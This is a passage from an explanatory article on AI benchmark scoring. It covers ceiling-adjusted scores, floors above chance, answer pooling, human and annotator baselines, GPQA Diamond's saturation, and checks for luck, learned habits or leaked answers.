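### Replacing 100% with the ceiling

The remedy is to change what the equation says about a test-taker that understands an item. Its average score is then the expected ceiling instead of 100%, so a test-taker that understands a share K of the items and guesses blindly on the rest has an expected score of

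score = K × ceiling + (1 − K) × floor

Solving for K gives the ceiling-adjusted score:

ceiling-adjusted score = (score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

With a ceiling of 85% and a floor of 25%, the denominator is 0.60 instead of 0.75.

| Test-taker | Score | Classical correction | Ceiling-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal test-taker, on average | 85% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Model | 82% | 0.76 | 0.95 |
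| People | 76% | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Blind guesser, on average | 25% | 0 | 0 |

This only rescales the scores, so two models keep the same order on a given benchmark. It is useful for judging how much room for improvement is left and for comparing benchmarks with different floors and ceilings.

The adjustment also magnifies errors. Each percentage point of raw score becomes 0.017 on the adjusted scale, so the standard deviation due to the ideal test-taker's luck, 1.65 points, becomes 0.03. Uncertainty about the ceiling matters more. If the 200 items are a sample and the true ceiling could be anywhere from 81% to 89%, the model's adjusted score could range from 1.02 at the lowest ceiling to 0.89 at the highest.

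An adjusted score can therefore exceed 1. It is better to report such a score than to cap it at 1, because a large excess is a useful warning. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* treats an excess as a warning only when it is larger than the confidence interval allows, which is a sensible rule here too.

Some benchmarks mix items with different numbers of options. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests models' understanding of audiovisual art, applies the classical correction to each item separately and averages the results. A right answer always scores 1 point, while a wrong answer loses 1 point on an item with two options and 1/9 of a point on an item with ten.

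The ceiling-adjusted formula doesn't work item by item. On a two-way tie with four options, a right answer would earn (1 − 0.25)/(0.5 − 0.25) = 3 points, and on a four-way tie the formula would divide by zero. It should be applied once, to the averages of the scores, floors and ceilings over all the items.

### A model that knows only the clear items

Suppose a model knows all 150 clear items in the invented benchmark and guesses blindly on the other 50. It scores 150 + 12.5 = 162.5 points on average, or 81.25%. Its ceiling-adjusted score is 0.5625/0.60 = 0.94, which looks like near-complete understanding, although the model knows only 75% of the items.

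The formula fails here because it assumes that the test-taker understands the same share of every kind of item. When the shares differ, the adjusted score is their weighted average, and the weight for each kind is the number of points that understanding its items earns over blind guessing.

| Defensible answers | Items | Points from understanding | Points from blind guessing | Difference | Weight |
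|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 37.5 | 112.5 | 93.75% |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 6.25% |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.83% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Miskeyed | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.83% |
| Total | 200 | 170 | 50 | 120 | 100% |

The clear items make up 75% of the benchmark but almost 94% of the weight. Understanding a four-way tie doesn't change the score, and understanding a miskeyed item lowers it, because a blind guess sometimes matches the wrong key and the correct answer never does.

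The adjusted score can also be too low. A model that understands all 50 problematic items but only 100 of the clear ones understands 75% of the benchmark. It scores 66.25%, and its adjusted score is 0.69.

Such uneven knowledge is plausible. Gema and colleagues audited MMLU and found that questions with several correct answers were concentrated in law and logic, so a model weak in law would do worse on those questions than on the rest.

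The classical correction gives 0.75 for the model at 81.25%, which is exactly right because this model either knows the one defensible answer or guesses blindly. But nobody can tell from the total alone which formula applies, since a model that understands 94% of every kind of item would have the same score.

If the audit has recorded which items are clear, scoring those 150 separately solves the problem. Their ceiling is 100%, so the classical correction applies to them, with its usual weaknesses. A model's score on the other 50 is much less informative. An ideal test-taker gets 20 of them right on average and a blind guesser 12.5, and luck gives each score a standard deviation of about 3 items. The guesser would match or beat the ideal test-taker about 6% of the time.

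### When ignorance scores more than 1/k

The correction needs the score that a test-taker would get without understanding the items, which may be higher than chance.

The keys may be unevenly placed. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 four-option questions that require simulating water chemistry. The key is option A in 31.5% of them and option D in 21.0%, so always answering A scores 31.5%. When the models had to answer directly, without the simulator or step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 27.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 27.5%, both above 25% but below the score for always answering A. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 42.0%. The classical correction converts this to 0.23 with a floor of 25% and to 0.15 with a floor of 31.5%.

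The higher floor is probably too strict in this case. If the keys of 200 items were placed at random, the most common letter would have about 29% of them on average, and 31.5% or more about 8% of the time. A model that hasn't seen the keys can't use the fact that A is the most common. GPT-5.4 tended to favour B, which was the key only 23.5% of the time. The higher floor makes sense if a model could have learned the pattern.

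Models can also beat chance by picking up a pattern from a few solved examples in the prompt. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, wrote 1,000 four-option questions out of random words, with a random option as the key, so nobody could know the answers. Each prompt began with five solved examples. When they put the key in the same position in every example and test question, some models scored above 95%, and no model averaged below 40%. Several models fell close to the 25% expected from guessing when dashes replaced the letters and the models had to write out the full answer. This is an extreme case, since few benchmarks put every key in the same position.

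The wording of the options can also help a model find the key. The strongest evidence in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* comes from Qwen3-4B, a small language model trained to find the key without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Options | Blind guessing | Trained on the options alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% |
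| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro has more answer options per question than MMLU to make guessing harder. The trained model still scored slightly higher on it than on MMLU, perhaps because the machine-written distractors differ in style from the original answers.

Using these figures as the floor would often subtract too much. Qwen3-4B reached 41% on MMLU-Pro after training on half of the test questions' options, but only 23% without such training. Most models under evaluation are closer to the second case, unless the benchmark has leaked into their training data.

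Models can answer some questions correctly from the options alone, partly because they know the subject. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options and read samples of their written reasoning. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, the school science benchmark. The models sometimes relied on a superficial cue, such as picking the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When models tried to guess the question on ARC, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they went on to choose the correct answer, and 9% of the time if they chose a wrong one. A model that can do this knows some science, so its score without the questions doesn't show what a test-taker with no knowledge would get.

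The BenchMarker audit by Balepur and colleagues uses a narrower test that would give a better floor. It counts an item as having a harmful shortcut only if models find the key from the options alone and infer a question that doesn't match the original.

The options can also mislead a model. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found that some models scored below chance when they saw only the options, usually on benchmarks whose makers had generated options for free-text questions. The right floor for those models may be lower than 1/k.

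The floor has little effect on the rescaled score of a model near the ceiling. If the floor were 35% on the invented benchmark instead of 25%, the rescaled score would drop from 0.95 to 0.94 for the model at 82% and from 0.85 to 0.82 for the people at 76%, but from 0.33 to 0.20 for a weak model at 45%. It is reasonable to use 1/k as the floor for the main figure and add a second figure with a higher floor when scores are low.

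### Elimination credit and answer pooling

None of these floors accounts for a test-taker that finds the answer by ruling out distractors. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measure how much that helps by making elimination harder. They take several questions about the same text, image or topic and pool all their options into one list. The model must assign one option to each question and may use each option only once. Five questions with four options each give a pool of 20, in which every option is a plausible answer to at least one question.

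A model that recognises the right answer should still find it in the pool. A model that chose it because the other three options looked worse now has 19 rivals to rule out. Eltahir and colleagues call the drop in accuracy the elimination credit:

elimination credit = multiple-choice accuracy − pooled accuracy

They tested 18 models on eight benchmarks, and pooling lowered every model's accuracy on every benchmark it took. The table shows four of the models on QuALITY, which asks questions about long articles. The last two columns show the results of the classical correction with floors of 1/4 and 1/20.

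| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Elimination credit | Corrected, multiple choice | Corrected, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.955 | 0.923 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.766 | 0.562 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.731 | 0.583 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.704 | 0.467 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

If models either knew an answer or guessed blindly, the two corrected columns would match. The gap between them is small for the strongest model and large for the weakest, so the classical correction leaves much partial knowledge in weak models' scores. Pooling also reverses the order of gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 3 12B.

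The name "elimination credit" is slightly misleading, because the drop also includes some blind guessing. A model that knows 61% of the answers and guesses the rest blindly would lose about 8 points because its chance of a lucky guess falls from 1/4 to 1/20. Qwen2.5-7B lost 24 points, so at least two thirds of its credit must come from something other than blind guessing. That share is probably higher, since 82% to 97% of the models' picks on QuALITY were among the question's own four options, and a guess among those still succeeds a quarter of the time.

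The drop could also come from the longer and more complicated prompt. To check this, Eltahir and colleagues kept the format but replaced all the wrong options with right answers to questions from other groups. Every text model then did at least as well on QuALITY as in ordinary multiple choice. The five models they ran on their own machines averaged 76% in multiple choice, 60% with the normal pool and 84% with the unrelated one. This rules out a large drop from the format, but unrelated options are so easy to reject that they could hide a small one.

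### When another question's option also fits

As with ambiguous items, interpreting the drop depends on assuming that no other option in the pool answers the question. If one does, even a model with perfect understanding may lose the point, and the elimination credit is too high. Pooling gives each question 16 new options that nobody wrote for it or checked against it.

Eltahir and colleagues screened for questions with more than one acceptable answer by showing three models each question, its pool of options and its correct answer, and asking whether any other option was also acceptable. At least two of the three models named one for 113 of 1,500 QuALITY questions (7.5%). In 36 cases, that option was the correct answer to another question in the group, and in the other 77 it was intended as a wrong option.

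The 36 cases may lower scores only slightly. For example, if the answer to question 2 also fits question 1, a careful test-taker notices that question 2 has no other answer, uses the shared option there, and gets both questions right.

The other 77 questions are a bigger problem because the extra option isn't the answer to any other question in the group. If pooling turned each of them into a two-way tie, an ideal test-taker would lose about 2.6 percentage points. That is most of the 3.2 points that Gemini 3.8 Flash lost, but only about a tenth of what Qwen2.5-7B lost. The effect may be smaller, since some of the 77 extra options may have been among the question's own distractors and would have caused a tie in ordinary multiple choice too. It could be larger if the screening models missed some second answers.

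The large credits of weak models are therefore solid evidence that they are eliminating wrong options, but a credit of 0.03 could come mostly from ambiguity, or from noise. Eltahir and colleagues don't interpret differences below 0.03 because grouping the questions differently can change a score by that much.

The effect is easier to see when a model has to get all five questions in a group right. Gemini 3.6 Flash managed this in 52.0% of all groups and in 56.2% of the groups without a flagged question. Its rate in ordinary multiple choice was 64.3% over all groups, so ambiguity may explain up to a third of the 12.3-point gap. But the unflagged groups may also be easier for other reasons, which would make that share smaller.

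Before pooling QuALITY, the team removed every question that at least two of three models could answer without the article. Half of the 3,972 questions met this criterion, compared with the 16% expected from blind guessing. This is another reason to doubt a floor of 1/k for a reading test.

### One hundred options

Adding distractors also makes elimination harder. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one misspelled or wrongly spaced sentence in a list of Korean sentences. They report chance-normalized accuracy, which is the classical correction for guessing under another name. If models either know the answer or guess blindly, this score should stay the same for any number of options.

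With the harder set of distractors, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.98 with four options to 0.86 with a hundred, and EXAONE-4.0's fell from 0.75 to 0.13. Some of the drop has causes other than the reduced benefit of ruling out wrong options. A longer list also gives a model more chances to mistake a correct sentence for a wrong one, and EXAONE-4.0 tended to pick from the first ten options.

Lee and Son could add so many distractors safely because spelling has fairly strict rules. They kept a sentence only if three spell checkers agreed on it, and they left out cases where two spellings are acceptable. On most subjects, extra options would create more ties between defensible answers. If each new distractor had a 1% chance of being defensible, 96 of them would add about one defensible answer to the average item.

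## Comparing human and model scores with the ceiling

A human baseline is usually lower than the expected ceiling because people also make mistakes on items with only one defensible answer. Suppose the scores on the invented 200-item benchmark split as follows between the 150 clear items and the 50 ambiguous or miskeyed ones.

| Test-taker | 150 clear items | 50 unclear items | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
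| Ideal test-taker, on average | 150 | 20 | 170 | 85% |
| People, on average | 133 | 19 | 152 | 76% |
| Model | 134 | 30 | 164 | 82% |

People score 18 points fewer than the ideal test-taker, and they lose 17 of those on clear items. Taking 76% as the ceiling would suggest that the model had passed it, but the model is still 3 percentage points below the ideal test-taker's score. The model's lead over people also looks odd, since 11 of the 12 extra points come from the unclear items.

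Pooling people's answers removes many of their mistakes. If each person gets 89% of the clear items right and their mistakes are independent, the majority of five people is right on about 99% of them, or 148 items. With the expected 20 hits on the unclear items, the group would score 84%, better than its average member and close to the ceiling. Voting doesn't help when the group finds two answers equally good, because its choice still has an even chance of matching the key. It also doesn't correct mistakes that most members share.

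Labels made by pooling people's answers can therefore still be wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows that a model's accuracy against such labels can serve as a lower bound on its true accuracy. For example, if yes-or-no labels are right 90% of the time and a model is right 98% of the time, with independent errors, the model scores only about 88% against the labels. The bound fails if the model has learned the labellers' mistakes. A model that reproduced these labels exactly would score 100% but be right only 90% of the time.

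### Agreement between people is not a limit

Another common stand-in for the ceiling is inter-annotator agreement, which measures how consistently two people label the same items. The argument is that if people agree with each other only 80% of the time, nobody should expect a model to agree with them more often.

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote the claim that a system can't score higher than the agreement between annotators from six papers, some by prominent researchers. Neither they nor a professional search service could find a source that establishes it. But they found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored above that agreement. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.84.

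Some of these comparisons are unreliable because they compare Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, with an F1 score, which doesn't. F1 combines the share of a system's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The two measures are about the same when chance agreement is close to zero, as in marking names in a text, but not in a yes-or-no task such as detecting lies.

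A model can score above the rate at which people agree with each other, even when both are measured the same way. In the earlier example of a 60/40 split, two random people agree 52% of the time, while a model that always gives the more popular answer matches a random person 60% of the time.

The model first has to learn which answer is more popular from training labels that may be noisy. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated this. Each case had a single number x, and two annotators independently labelled the case positive with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training cases, and both labelled the same 100 test cases. A simple statistical model trained on their labels had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators on the test cases, compared with 0.58 between the annotators.

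Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds for a positive label, varied how consistent they were, and let them use a second clue that the model didn't have. They also tried models that sampled their answers from their predicted probabilities. The model beat the agreement between annotators in 46 of the 54 combinations, and seven of the eight exceptions involved models that sampled their answers. Differences between the annotators' thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other.

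Low agreement is still a reason to expect low scores, since agreement had a correlation of 0.48 with the model's performance in the basic simulation. The simulated models trained on labels from the same two people who scored them. A language model may lack this advantage and have to learn from other data which answers people prefer.

Agreement can also be higher than the ceiling. Two ideal test-takers who guess independently would agree on 87% of the invented benchmark, 2 points above their average score. The difference comes from the four miskeyed items. Assuming each has one defensible answer, both test-takers choose it and lose the point. Two of the people in the table would agree on only about 71% of the items if they made independent mistakes on the clear items and treated the unclear ones like ideal test-takers. People with the same preferences would agree more often. For example, if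 everyone picks "proud" for Ash, they all agree on that item but are all marked wrong.

A human score can be a useful comparison even if it isn't the highest possible score. For *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) had ten people correct the same 50 student essays. When they scored people against one another's corrections, nobody exceeded 75% on a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision. They argue that it is unreasonable to expect more from a machine, and propose dividing a system's score by the human score. The ratio is easy to interpret but can exceed 1 if a system learns which corrections are most common.

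Their data also show how valid alternatives can look like disagreement. All ten people corrected a sentence that began "To put it in the nutshell", and each produced a different version.

### Three different limits in essay scoring

Research on automated essay scoring offers a way to separate the ceiling, one person's score and the agreement between two people. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, assumes that each rater's score is the essay's true score plus a random error, and that a program has to predict the average of two raters' scores.

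Let ρ₁ be the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of the variation in that rater's scores that comes from true differences between essays. Averaging two raters halves the variance of the error, so the reliability of the average is

ρ₂ = 2ρ₁/(1 + ρ₁)

A program that predicted every true score perfectly would correlate at √ρ₂ with the average, because it could not predict the error left in the average. A program that made errors as large as one rater's would correlate at √(ρ₁ρ₂) with the average. The correlation between two raters is ρ₁. With ρ₁ = 0.5, these three correlations are 0.82, 0.58 and 0.50.

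Essay researchers usually report quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. Kappa is close to the correlation between two sets of scores when they have the same average and spread. The table shows Uto's averages for two collections of essays. The last two columns give the results for BERT, an older language model, and for a stronger system on each collection.

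| Collection | Two raters | Program as good as one rater | Perfect program | BERT | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.926 | 0.752 | 0.817 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.816 | 0.538 | 0.685 |

On ELLIPSE, the stronger system scores well above the agreement between raters (0.501) but still 0.13 below the ceiling. Someone who took 0.501 as the limit would think nothing was left to improve. The comparison with the stronger systems is approximate, because their developers built the target scores or divided the essays slightly differently.

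The formula worked well in simulations. On a scale from 0 to 10, when rater errors had a standard deviation of 2 points, it estimated a ceiling kappa of 0.901, close to the 0.890 that the true scores reached. Two raters reached only 0.683.

Real raters' errors may not be independent, although the formula assumes they are. If both raters penalize untidy grammar too heavily, averaging their scores doesn't remove the bias, and a program that predicts the true scores will do worse than the formula implies. However, a program trained on those raters' scores could learn the bias and avoid this loss.

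These formulas work only with numerical scores, so they don't apply to multiple-choice items, but the distinction still does. The corresponding figures for the invented benchmark are 85% for the ceiling, 76% for the human baseline and about 71% for agreement between two people.

### Comparing people and models on clear items

A single overall score can hide a large difference between people and models. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* using CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Five radiologists had voted on each possible finding in 500 images, and the majority vote became the label. Three other radiologists and four AI models then took the same test.

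The other radiologists matched the label 95% of the time when the five voters were unanimous and 63% of the time when the vote was three to two. Elangovan and colleagues predict such results with a coin-toss model, in which an expert's chance of matching the majority label equals the share of voters who chose it, or 60% for a three-to-two vote.

Radiologists outscored the AI models when their votes were unanimous, but not when they were most divided. On whether an X-ray showed a support device, the radiologists' F1 fell from 0.98 on unanimous images to 0.72 on the most divided ones, while two of the leading models stayed close to 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. They point to earlier studies that reported expert-level performance on CheXpert based on overall F1 scores of 0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists.

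The coin-toss figure is another human baseline, because it predicts a typical expert's score. A model could score higher by choosing the finding that most radiologists favour.

The invented benchmark has the same problem. The model leads people by 6 points overall, but on the clear items it gets 134 right and they get 133. The clear items therefore provide almost no evidence that the model is better at the subject, although the total suggests it is.

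### The case of GPQA

GPQA is a set of difficult four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its history shows how easily people can apply a ceiling to the wrong questions. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts in the same field tried to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field got only 34% right, even with web access and an average of over 30 minutes per question.

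The expert validators matched the key 65% of the time on the unfiltered set, which contains every question the writers submitted. In a quarter of the cases where they disagreed with the key, they acknowledged or described their own mistake. Discounting those mistakes adds about 9 points (a quarter of 35) and raises the match rate to 74%.

David Rein, the benchmark's lead author, proposed using the 74% rate of expert agreement as a ceiling. On the unfiltered set, he would take a rising score up to 74% to mean better science. He would not read gains above that purely as improvement, because the remaining questions probably contain mistakes.

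Rein also pointed out that a model could score above such a ceiling by learning to predict the question writers' mistakes. Some mistakes are systematic, and others are so obvious that an expert can see what the writer meant. In one quantum computing question, the wording and a coefficient are both wrong, but a physicist could still tell which option was the intended answer. A fault in a question lowers the ceiling only if it makes the keyed answer indefensible or makes another option defensible too.

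If the validators had made no mistakes except those they admitted, 74% would be a good estimate of the expected ceiling, since it would be the average score of people who understood every question. They probably made other mistakes too, so the true ceiling of the unfiltered set is likely to be higher.

Most reported scores, however, are for GPQA Diamond, a filtered set of 198 questions. It includes a question only if most of the non-experts got it wrong and either both validators matched the key, or one did and the other made a clear mistake. Rein estimated that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are valid, and guessed that the share was near the top of that range. Validators can agree with a bad key by accident or for the wrong reason, but this should be rare.

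A rough worst case still gives Diamond a fairly high ceiling. Suppose all the unexplained disagreement in the unfiltered set came from two-way ties. Validators would match the key on half of these, so 52% of the questions would be ties to produce 26% disagreement. Two validators who chose independently would both match the key on only a quarter of the ties, so after filtering, ties would make up about 21% of the questions and the expected ceiling would be about 89%. If the disagreement came from wrong keys instead, the filter would remove nearly all of them and the ceiling would be close to 100%.

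Models now score above even that worst-case ceiling. When GPQA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page listed GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. In the worst case, an ideal test-taker who guessed on the ties would get about 21 wrong, with a standard deviation of 3.2. Either Diamond has far fewer ties than in the worst case, or the model can predict which answer the writers chose.

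The second possibility is plausible. The filter favours ties on which experts lean the same way as the writer, and a model with the same leaning would match those keys too. The questions have also been public for three years, so models may have seen the answers in training.

The score of 96.3% therefore doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra passed a ceiling of 74%, because the 74% applies to a different set of questions. For the same reason, it doesn't show how far the model beats experts. Artificial Analysis says experts score 65% on the 198 Diamond questions, but the validators got that score on the unfiltered set. They would score close to 100% on Diamond, because the filter removed most of the questions they got wrong. A fair human baseline for Diamond needs experts who played no part in choosing the questions. OpenAI cites an expert baseline of 70% for GPQA, which is another reason to state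 who answered which questions.

Diamond can no longer separate the best models. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% at one setting and 96.1% at another, a difference of less than half a question. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3% on the same page and 94.4% on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) leaderboard, so changing the tester shifts the score about as much as changing the model. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA clearly saturated.

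It would be more useful to examine the questions that strong models still get wrong. In an example from Land and Bikel, a question asks what researchers must do before simulating how an invented molecule, Xantheraquin, binds to a target. The keyed answer is "3 and 4", but strong models tend to choose "2, 3 and 4". Only an expert can judge whether step 2 is a tempting mistake or a defensible part of the answer.

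### Testing for luck on the unclear items

A score can exceed the expected ceiling because of luck, a ceiling estimate that is too low, leaked answers, or a test-taker who has learned patterns in the answer key. Luck is the easiest explanation to test, because the number of defensible answers determines how much luck to expect.

The test should use the unclear items alone, since mistakes on clear items can hide an excess. The model in the invented benchmark scores 82% overall, which is below the ceiling and looks unremarkable. But it has 30 hits on the 50 unclear items, where an ideal test-taker averages 20. The test compares the difference with the standard deviation from guessing:

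z = (hits − expected hits) ÷ √(sum of 1/m × (1 − 1/m) over the ambiguous items)

The standard deviation is √10.92, or 3.3, so z = (30 − 20)/3.3 = 3.0. An ideal test-taker would get 30 or more hits about once in 500 attempts. People's 19 hits are within a third of a standard deviation of the expected 20.

Such a result is less surprising if it is the best of many. If 100 models understood every item and guessed independently, the chance that at least one got 30 or more hits would be almost one in five. The person running the test should therefore choose the model in advance or account for the number of models tested.

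Luck affects scores more when the question set is small. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that someone with a 60% chance of answering each item correctly has a 17% chance of getting at least 8 out of 10, but only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of getting at least 80 out of 100.

Ruling out luck requires new items, because a model may have fixed preferences that happen to match the original keys, and rerunning the same items would reproduce those matches. If the excess was luck, the model should match the key on about 40% of a new set of unclear items in the same proportions.

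The new set has to be large enough to detect a real effect. Suppose the model really does match 70% of two-way ties because it has learned a habit of the writers. With 50 new unclear items, the result would be significant at the usual 5% level only a little more than half the time. With 200, it would be significant about 98% of the time, but finding that many unclear items would mean auditing about 800 items.

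### When it isn't luck

The auditors may have counted too many defensible answers. If 10 of the 30 two-way ties really had only one defensible answer, and the key listed it, an ideal test-taker would average 25 hits instead of 20. It would then get 30 or more hits about 6% of the time, so a score that high would not be strong evidence of anything.

The people who check the labels can also be wrong. *TamilEOT* bases its ceiling on 197 human judgments of telephone speech, three of which were mistaken. All seven labellers disagreed with those three judgments, and listening again showed that the labellers were right. Without the correction, the study would have counted correct labels as errors and set the ceiling too low.

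The best check is to have new experts review the unclear items without seeing the key, the first verdicts or the model's answers. Two cheaper checks can show where to start:

- Look at people's hits on the same items. If people who haven't seen the key also match it much more often than expected, the answers may not be equally good after all. In the invented benchmark people got 19 hits, so this gives no reason to doubt the counts.
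- Compare many models' answers. On a true tie, models that do well on the clear items should match the key no more often than others that can also rule out the indefensible options. If they do, the key may be the better answer, although strong models may also be better at spotting the writers' habits.

If the counts hold up, the model may have learned how the benchmark's makers choose their answers. In *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024), for example, models classified recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. On a dataset called TUAB, they exceeded the usual 82% to 88% agreement between specialists. The paper attributes this to one team having labelled TUAB, because a model can learn that team's judgment. On a related dataset, where models should gain little from this according to the paper, they only approached the upper end of that range.

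This kind of habit can legitimately raise a score to the best-guess ceiling. A test-taker with a 70% chance of choosing the keyed answer on each two-way tie would average 26 correct answers on the unclear items and get 30 or more about 13% of the time.

One can test whether a model relies on a particular habit by looking at the ties where that habit gives the wrong answer. In the invented benchmark, the key is the longer answer in 21 of the 30 two-way ties, so a model that always picks the longer answer gets the other nine wrong. If a model matches the key on eight of those nine, length can't explain those matches, and guessing would match at least eight only about 2% of the time. The model may have learned another habit, or it may have seen the answers.

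*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) uses three tests for leaked items. One measures the probability a model assigns to the least likely words in an item, which should be higher if the item was in its training data. Another checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the benchmark in its published order than in a shuffled order. Both of these tests need the model's word probabilities, which developers don't always provide.

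The remaining test needs only the model's replies. It hides one wrong option and asks the model to supply it. Knowing the subject helps much less with reproducing an unusual wrong answer word for word than with finding the right answer. The test works poorly when the hidden option is easy to guess, such as the missing number in a regular series. A model that reproduces the option may also have been trained on the questions without the answer key, so passing the test doesn't prove that the answers leaked.

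Miskeyed items give more direct evidence about where a model's answers come from. An ideal test-taker matches none of the four wrong keys in the invented benchmark, and a blind guesser has a 1 in 256 chance of matching all four. A model that matches all four has probably seen the key or shares the question writer's misconceptions. Either could also explain why one reward model agreed with so many apparently wrong labels.

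The table shows what each explanation predicts. The new items should be unpublished and come from the same writers, and the original auditors should count the defensible answers to each one.

| Explanation | Hits on new unclear items | New experts' counts | Ties that break a known habit | Hidden wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Fall to about 40% | Unchanged | No clear pattern | Model rarely supplies them |
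| Ceiling too low | Stay high | Fewer defensible answers | Often right | Model rarely supplies them |
| Learned habits | Stay high | Unchanged | Mostly wrong | Model rarely supplies them |
| Leaked answers | Fall to about 40% | Unchanged | Mostly right | Model often supplies them |

Several explanations can be true at once. If a recount turns five of the two-way ties into clear items, the expected number of hits rises from 20 to 22.5, and the model's 30 hits are still 2.4 standard deviations above that number. The other checks are then worth running with the corrected counts.

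## Repairing or rescoring the ambiguous items

Reporting a ceiling makes a flawed benchmark easier to interpret but doesn't fix it. The alternative is to change the items or their scoring so that an ideal test-taker would get 100%. The table shows how several such changes would affect the invented benchmark of 200 four-option items, assuming each of the four miskeyed items has one defensible answer.

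| Change | Items | Ideal test-taker | Blind guesser | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 85% | 25% | 120 |
| Correct the four wrong keys | 200 | 87% | 25% | 124 |
| Drop all 50 unclear items | 150 | 100% | 25% | 112.5 |
| Correct the keys and accept any defensible answer | 200 | 100% | 33% | 133.5 |
| Reword the 50 items so that each has one answer | 200 | 100% | 25% | 150 |
| Ask for every defensible option | 200 | 100% | 7% | 187 |

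The gap is how many more points the ideal test-taker earns than a blind guesser, and a wider gap usually makes it easier to tell test-takers apart. Dropping the ambiguous items narrows the gap slightly, because a test-taker who can see that two answers are equally defensible earns a little more on those items, on average, than a blind guesser.

### Dropping items

Dropping the ambiguous items is the simplest repair. Anyone can recompute the old scores without running the models again, but only if developers saved their models' answers to each item and not just the totals. In the example, the model's score rises from 82% to 89.3% and people's from 76% to 88.7%, so the model's lead shrinks from 6 points to less than one.

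The University of Tennessee's *COM-G06 Rekey Guidelines for Preclinical Exam Questions* forbid dropping questions because students who knew the material would lose credit. The usual alternative is to give everyone the point. Dorans (1983), in *Effects on Score Distribution of Deleting an Unkeyable Item From a Test*, counts both as ways of deleting an item. Both leave the same point gap between any two test-takers but give different percentages. Crediting everyone for the 50 unclear items would put the model at 92%, people at 91.5% and a blind guesser at 44%. VU Amsterdam tells its teachers that they can keep the old pass mark if they credit everyone, but must set a new one if they remove questions. An AI benchmark has no pass mark and no students to compensate, so dropping the item is clearer.

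Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, mostly dropped faulty questions to make "platinum benchmarks", clean enough that a reliable model should score 100%. They gave questions from fifteen older datasets to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answers and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

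| Dataset | Questions before | Questions after | Average errors per model before | Average errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 164 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| SVAMP (school maths) | 300 | 273 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 300 | 274 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| MMLU high school maths | 270 | 268 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 195 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Faulty questions account for most of the errors on SQuAD2.0 and SVAMP, about half of those on GSM8K, and very few on the last two datasets. Assuming that a strong model's last few errors come from faulty questions is therefore risky. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, still got 0.75% of the cleaned questions wrong on average.

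Inspecting only the questions that models miss leaves some ties in the benchmark, as described earlier. It also inflates the scores of the models used for the search. Removing only the 20 unclear items that the invented model missed would give it a score of 91%, about 2 points higher than removing all 50 unclear items.

### Correcting keys and rewording items

Correcting a wrong key changes one entry in the answer file, and evaluators can then rescore the saved answers. Rewording a question takes more work because the saved answers were to the old wording, so every model has to answer the item again.

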